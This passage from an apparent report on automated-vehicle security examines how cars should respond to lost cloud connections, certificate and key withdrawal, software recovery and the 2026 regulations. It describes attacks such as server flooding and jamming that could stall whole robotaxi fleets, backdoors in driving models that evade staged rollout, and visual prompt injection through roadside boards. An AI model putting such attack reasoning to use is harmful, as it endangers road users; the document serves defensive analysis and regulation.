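A car that stops on a railway crossing, applies its parking brake and switches on its hazard lights would fit a literal description of the end state, but the risk would clearly not be minimal. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering association SAE pointed out in April 2026 that makers would not have to report a car that reached the required state in an unsafe place, or one that caused conflicts on the way there. A maker could then report no failures while its cars were blocking traffic.

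### Should a car stop whenever it loses the cloud?

A simple rule would be to stop every time the connection fails. The argument for it is:

1. A stopped car is safe.
2. Connection losses are rare, and they affect cars independently.
3. Service soon resumes.
4. Therefore, a car that loses the cloud should stop.

The first premise holds in a car park but not on a motorway. A driver approaching a stationary car at 30 metres per second, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, needs about 110 metres to stop. A bend or the crest of a hill may hide the stationary car until the driver is closer than that. Stopped cars can also harm people who never come near them, for example by delaying an ambulance. Smy's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* repeats a report that linked at least three road accidents to the disruption after Baidu's robotaxis stalled in Wuhan.

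The second premise is mistaken because the average car's downtime doesn't show how many cars stop at once. If 1,000 cars are each disconnected 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year, and the losses are independent, an average of one car is stationary at any moment, which would hardly affect a city's traffic. If the cars lose their connection because one server fails for nine hours, the average for each car is about the same, but all 1,000 stop together.

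An attacker can produce the second pattern deliberately by flooding the server, without breaking into a car or forging a message. Under the stopping rule, this cheap attack on a website-like service would block roads across a whole city, and attackers would know in advance exactly what effect it would have.

Local jamming undermines the third premise. A car travelling at 30 metres per second past the 1-watt jammer considered earlier is affected for about 160 metres. If the car brakes firmly as soon as it loses the connection, it stops after 64 metres, inside the jammed stretch, and stays disconnected for as long as the jammer runs. If it kept driving, it would reconnect within seconds.

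Reconnecting may not get a car moving again. GlobalAutoRegs reports that under China's new standard for automated driving, a Level 3 car (one that drives itself but may ask a person to take over) cannot reactivate its automated system after a minimal risk manoeuvre until someone restarts the powertrain. A short interruption could therefore end the automated trip. Smy puts the Wuhan outage at around two hours.

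The argument holds for a vehicle that cannot keep its lane or brake for obstacles without the server, such as the small robot that Al Islam and El-Wakeel drove from a workstation. Stopping is better than continuing without those abilities, but this dependence on the server is a reason to keep such a vehicle off public roads. If a car has a competent onboard system, losing the cloud should remove only the functions that need it.

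### Driving on, pulling over and remote help

Each alternative to an immediate stop depends on something that an attack might also remove.

| Response | What it needs | When it fails | What an attacker gains by causing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on with onboard systems | Safe driving without the adviser | The car meets a scene it cannot interpret | Little, until that happens |
| Pull over | An onboard lane change and a free space | No shoulder, or heavy traffic | Parked cars and cancelled trips |
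| Ask a remote worker | A working link and a free worker | Jamming, or many requests at once | A long queue |
| Stop in the lane | Working brakes | Fast roads, tunnels, railway crossings | A blocked lane for every car affected |

The most effective way to limit the impact of an attack on a fleet is for cars to keep driving when they lose their connection. Suppose one car in 50 meets a lane closure or similar obstacle each hour. If the server fails for an hour, about 20 cars in a fleet of 1,000 get stuck, in different places and at different times. A car could also drive more slowly, avoid known roadworks and accept no new passengers until the connection returns.

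Pulling over is the natural next step if the connection stays down or the onboard system reaches its limits, but it requires more capability than stopping. Ma and colleagues' onboard-only system could check and carry out a lane change but could not propose one, so it could not have moved to the shoulder. A fixed rule that looks for a free space on the right would fill this gap without a language model.

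BSI's *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems* divides remote support into monitoring, assistance and driving. Someone who only watches or confirms a route can tolerate a delay of seconds. A remote driver needs continuous video and controls that respond quickly, so a weak jammer can make remote driving unsafe while remote assistance still works.

The number of remote workers matters as much as the link. Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, issued in October 2026, normally require one remote safety officer per car but allow one for every three with approval, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial English-language guide. If three cars sharing an officer asked for help at once and each answer took two minutes, the last car would wait four minutes. With one worker for about 43 cars, the ratio Waymo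 reported in March, the last car would wait about 84 minutes. Shanghai also requires the operator to send someone to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. That is practical for one breakdown, but a hundred at once would need close to a hundred people.

If the driving computer is suspected of being hacked, the car should stop as soon as it can do so without causing a crash, because driving on would leave the attacker in control. The hacked computer can't be relied on to stop the car, so a separate, simpler controller with its own access to the brakes has to do it. The maker must isolate that controller from the software it is meant to override.

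### Withdrawing certificates and keys

Once an authority has good evidence that a car is sending false V2X messages, it can withdraw the car's certificates. This is harder when the car changes pseudonyms, because a car that uses 20 certificates a week has about 3,100 for three years. Listing them all would make the withdrawal list very long and let anyone link the car's past messages and work out where it had been.

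The US design in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* avoids both problems with a chain of secret numbers, or seeds. In simplified form, each week's seed comes from the previous one:

s_(i+1) = H(s_i)

where H is a one-way function, easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. Every certificate for week i carries a label calculated from s_i. To withdraw a car's certificates, the authority publishes the current week's seed. Other cars can then calculate the labels for this week and all later ones and ignore messages that carry them. They cannot calculate earlier seeds, so the car's movements in past weeks stay private. In the full design, two organisations each hold a separate chain and every label depends on both, so neither organisation can track a car alone.

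Withdrawal protects only cars that have received the new list, and jamming can block its delivery. The hacked car also stays on the road under the attacker's control, though cars with the list ignore what it sends.

A cloud adviser's stolen key needs a different procedure, because the car must be told to stop trusting a server it has always trusted. The maker can sign this instruction with a second key, which it keeps offline. If the stolen key could also authorise such changes, the thief could use it to make cars reject the real server.

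Short-lived server certificates avoid the need for an instruction. If each certificate expires after a day, the maker can stop renewing a stolen one, and it becomes useless within 24 hours. However, an attacker who blocks renewals for more than a day also disconnects every car from the genuine adviser. A longer validity period would keep cars connected through longer outages, but it would also give a thief more time to use a stolen certificate.

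### Repair, updates and a gradual return

If an intruder gets into the server, the operator should first isolate it and copy its logs, then withdraw the old keys and accounts, rebuild the software from a trusted copy, and only then issue new keys. If the operator issues new keys while the intruder is still on the server, the intruder can steal those too. Changing the password may not secure a stolen account, because a session the thief has already opened can stay active until someone ends it.

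A car receives the repair as a signed update. It calculates a digital fingerprint of the file and checks the maker's signature on that fingerprint. It should also compare version numbers, because an attacker could otherwise send an old update that still has a valid signature and bring back a flaw the maker has fixed.

This protection complicates recovery from a backdoor in a driving model. To return cars to the last clean model, the maker has to sign it again under a new version number, because the cars block older versions. The maker also has to know which model was clean, and if the attacker tampered with training data a year ago, every version since then is suspect.

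Cars often keep two copies of their software and install an update over the inactive one. If the new version fails to start, the car returns to the old one. This works well against a damaged file, but it would not catch a hacked model that starts normally.

Releasing an update in stages limits the harm from an unnoticed fault. If a fault affects one car in 500, there is an 86% chance that it will affect at least one of the first 1,000 cars updated. A backdoor that waits for a rare trigger might affect none of them. Staging also leaves the rest of the fleet with any flaw the update fixes for longer, so an urgent security repair may justify a faster release than a new feature would.

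If every car reconnects at once, their requests can overload a server that has just recovered. The operator can instead restore service gradually, reconnecting cars in groups and starting with functions that have little influence on driving.

### What the cybersecurity rules require

Most of these duties fall on carmakers through type approval, in which an authority accepts a vehicle design before sale. UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to have a cybersecurity management system, which it defines as a "systematic risk-based approach" to cyber threats.

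| Rule | Status | Detection and response | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding in countries that apply it | Monitor, detect and respond to attacks; keep data for analysis; report to the authority at least once a year | Treats a compromised update as a threat to address |
| UN Regulation 156 | Binding in countries that apply it | Not its subject | Protect updates against tampering; recover or reach a safe state if one fails |
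| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary industry standard | Monitor for weaknesses, assess them and plan the response to incidents | Covers updates as part of maintenance |
| GB 44495-2024 | Mandatory in China | Management system, with technical requirements and tests for connections, communications and data | Includes the security of updates; GB 44496-2024 covers the update process |

China's two standards have applied to new vehicle types since 1 July 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

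Regulation 155 covers many of the attacks described in earlier sections. Its list of threats includes spoofed satellite and V2X messages, fake vehicles made to appear real, and attacks that stop a maker's servers from working. It calls for recovery measures where a service depends on those servers. But the regulation mainly governs the maker's processes. It requires a response within a reasonable time and sets no specific time limit for a car to reject false advice.

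The regulation also has a gap for robotaxi companies. Makers must manage risks from their suppliers, but the company operating the cars is a customer, according to a British proposal from April 2026 summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026). If someone hacks that company, its computers could send unauthorised requests to the vehicles. Britain wants makers to identify this risk and tell operators what minimum security their workstations need. The company providing the cloud adviser would normally count as a supplier, so the existing duty should already cover it.

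### Lost connections in the automated-driving rules of 2026

In June 2026 a UN forum approved two texts, for different groups of countries, that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully automated driving. One of them, Regulation 185, is not yet final, although *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the security company AUTOCRYPT, treats both as formally adopted. Countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026).

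GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that the UN rules depend more on a maker's safety case, its documented argument that the system is safe, than on fixed tests. A maker would therefore have to justify its response to a lost connection, but the summaries of the rules mention no universal duty to stop or to keep driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed reporting guidance that gives an interruption of remote interaction as an example of a communication problem. This guidance would help authorities learn about outages afterwards.

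Remote help is still loosely defined. The draft regulation uses "remote" 19 times but defines only remote termination, switching off the automated system from a distance, according to a proposal for the next version summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. In a separate proposal for the guidance, "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" both mean that the car receives help with a tactical decision but continues to do all the driving. That matches the limited role of the adviser in Ma and colleagues' system.

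China's GB 44721-2026 is more specific about how a car should stop. It applies to Level 3 cars and to Level 4 cars, which need no human backup within their operating conditions. New types must comply from 1 July 2027 and all types a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 3 car that gets no response from its driver must be able to change lanes and should try to stop at the roadside, where it doesn't obstruct traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. A Level 4 car likewise stops in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. A lost connection leaves the steering and brakes intact, so stopping in the lane for that reason alone would be hard to justify.

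TechNode reports that the final text also covers remote assistance. The June version would require an onboard response to an unstable connection, similar to the fallback that Parsa and colleagues recommend. It would let the maker decide whether the vehicle drives on or pulls over.

### Do the rules address language models?

None of the binding rules appears to contain a requirement specific to language models. Regulations 155 and 156 date from 2020 and ISO/SAE 21434 from 2021, before carmakers used such models for driving. Their general requirements still apply, so a carmaker has to assess the risk of a hacked cloud adviser much as it would for any other server, and treat a new driving model like any other software update.

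It is less clear whether Regulation 155 covers visual prompt injection. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A printed board beside the road does not touch any component, and the camera works correctly when it records the text. A regulator could reasonably argue that the board threatens the computer that interprets it, or that misreading a sign is a driving safety issue. A careful maker would test for the attack under both cybersecurity and driving safety, but the wording would allow a maker to omit it from both.

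A document on AI in vehicle safety systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, covers transformers (the type of network behind most language models) and generative AI. It states that regulated safety systems do not learn while in use. Retraining creates a new version, which the maker must validate and reassess before releasing it as a controlled update under Regulation 156. If makers follow this, the gradual drift that Yang and colleagues warn of could come only from false data collected for retraining.

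On 10 November 2026, China's vehicle standards committee published six draft documents for comment. Their subjects include the information security of automotive AI and the testing of driving systems built around a single end-to-end model. Comments are due by 10 December, and the final documents would be guidance, not mandatory requirements.
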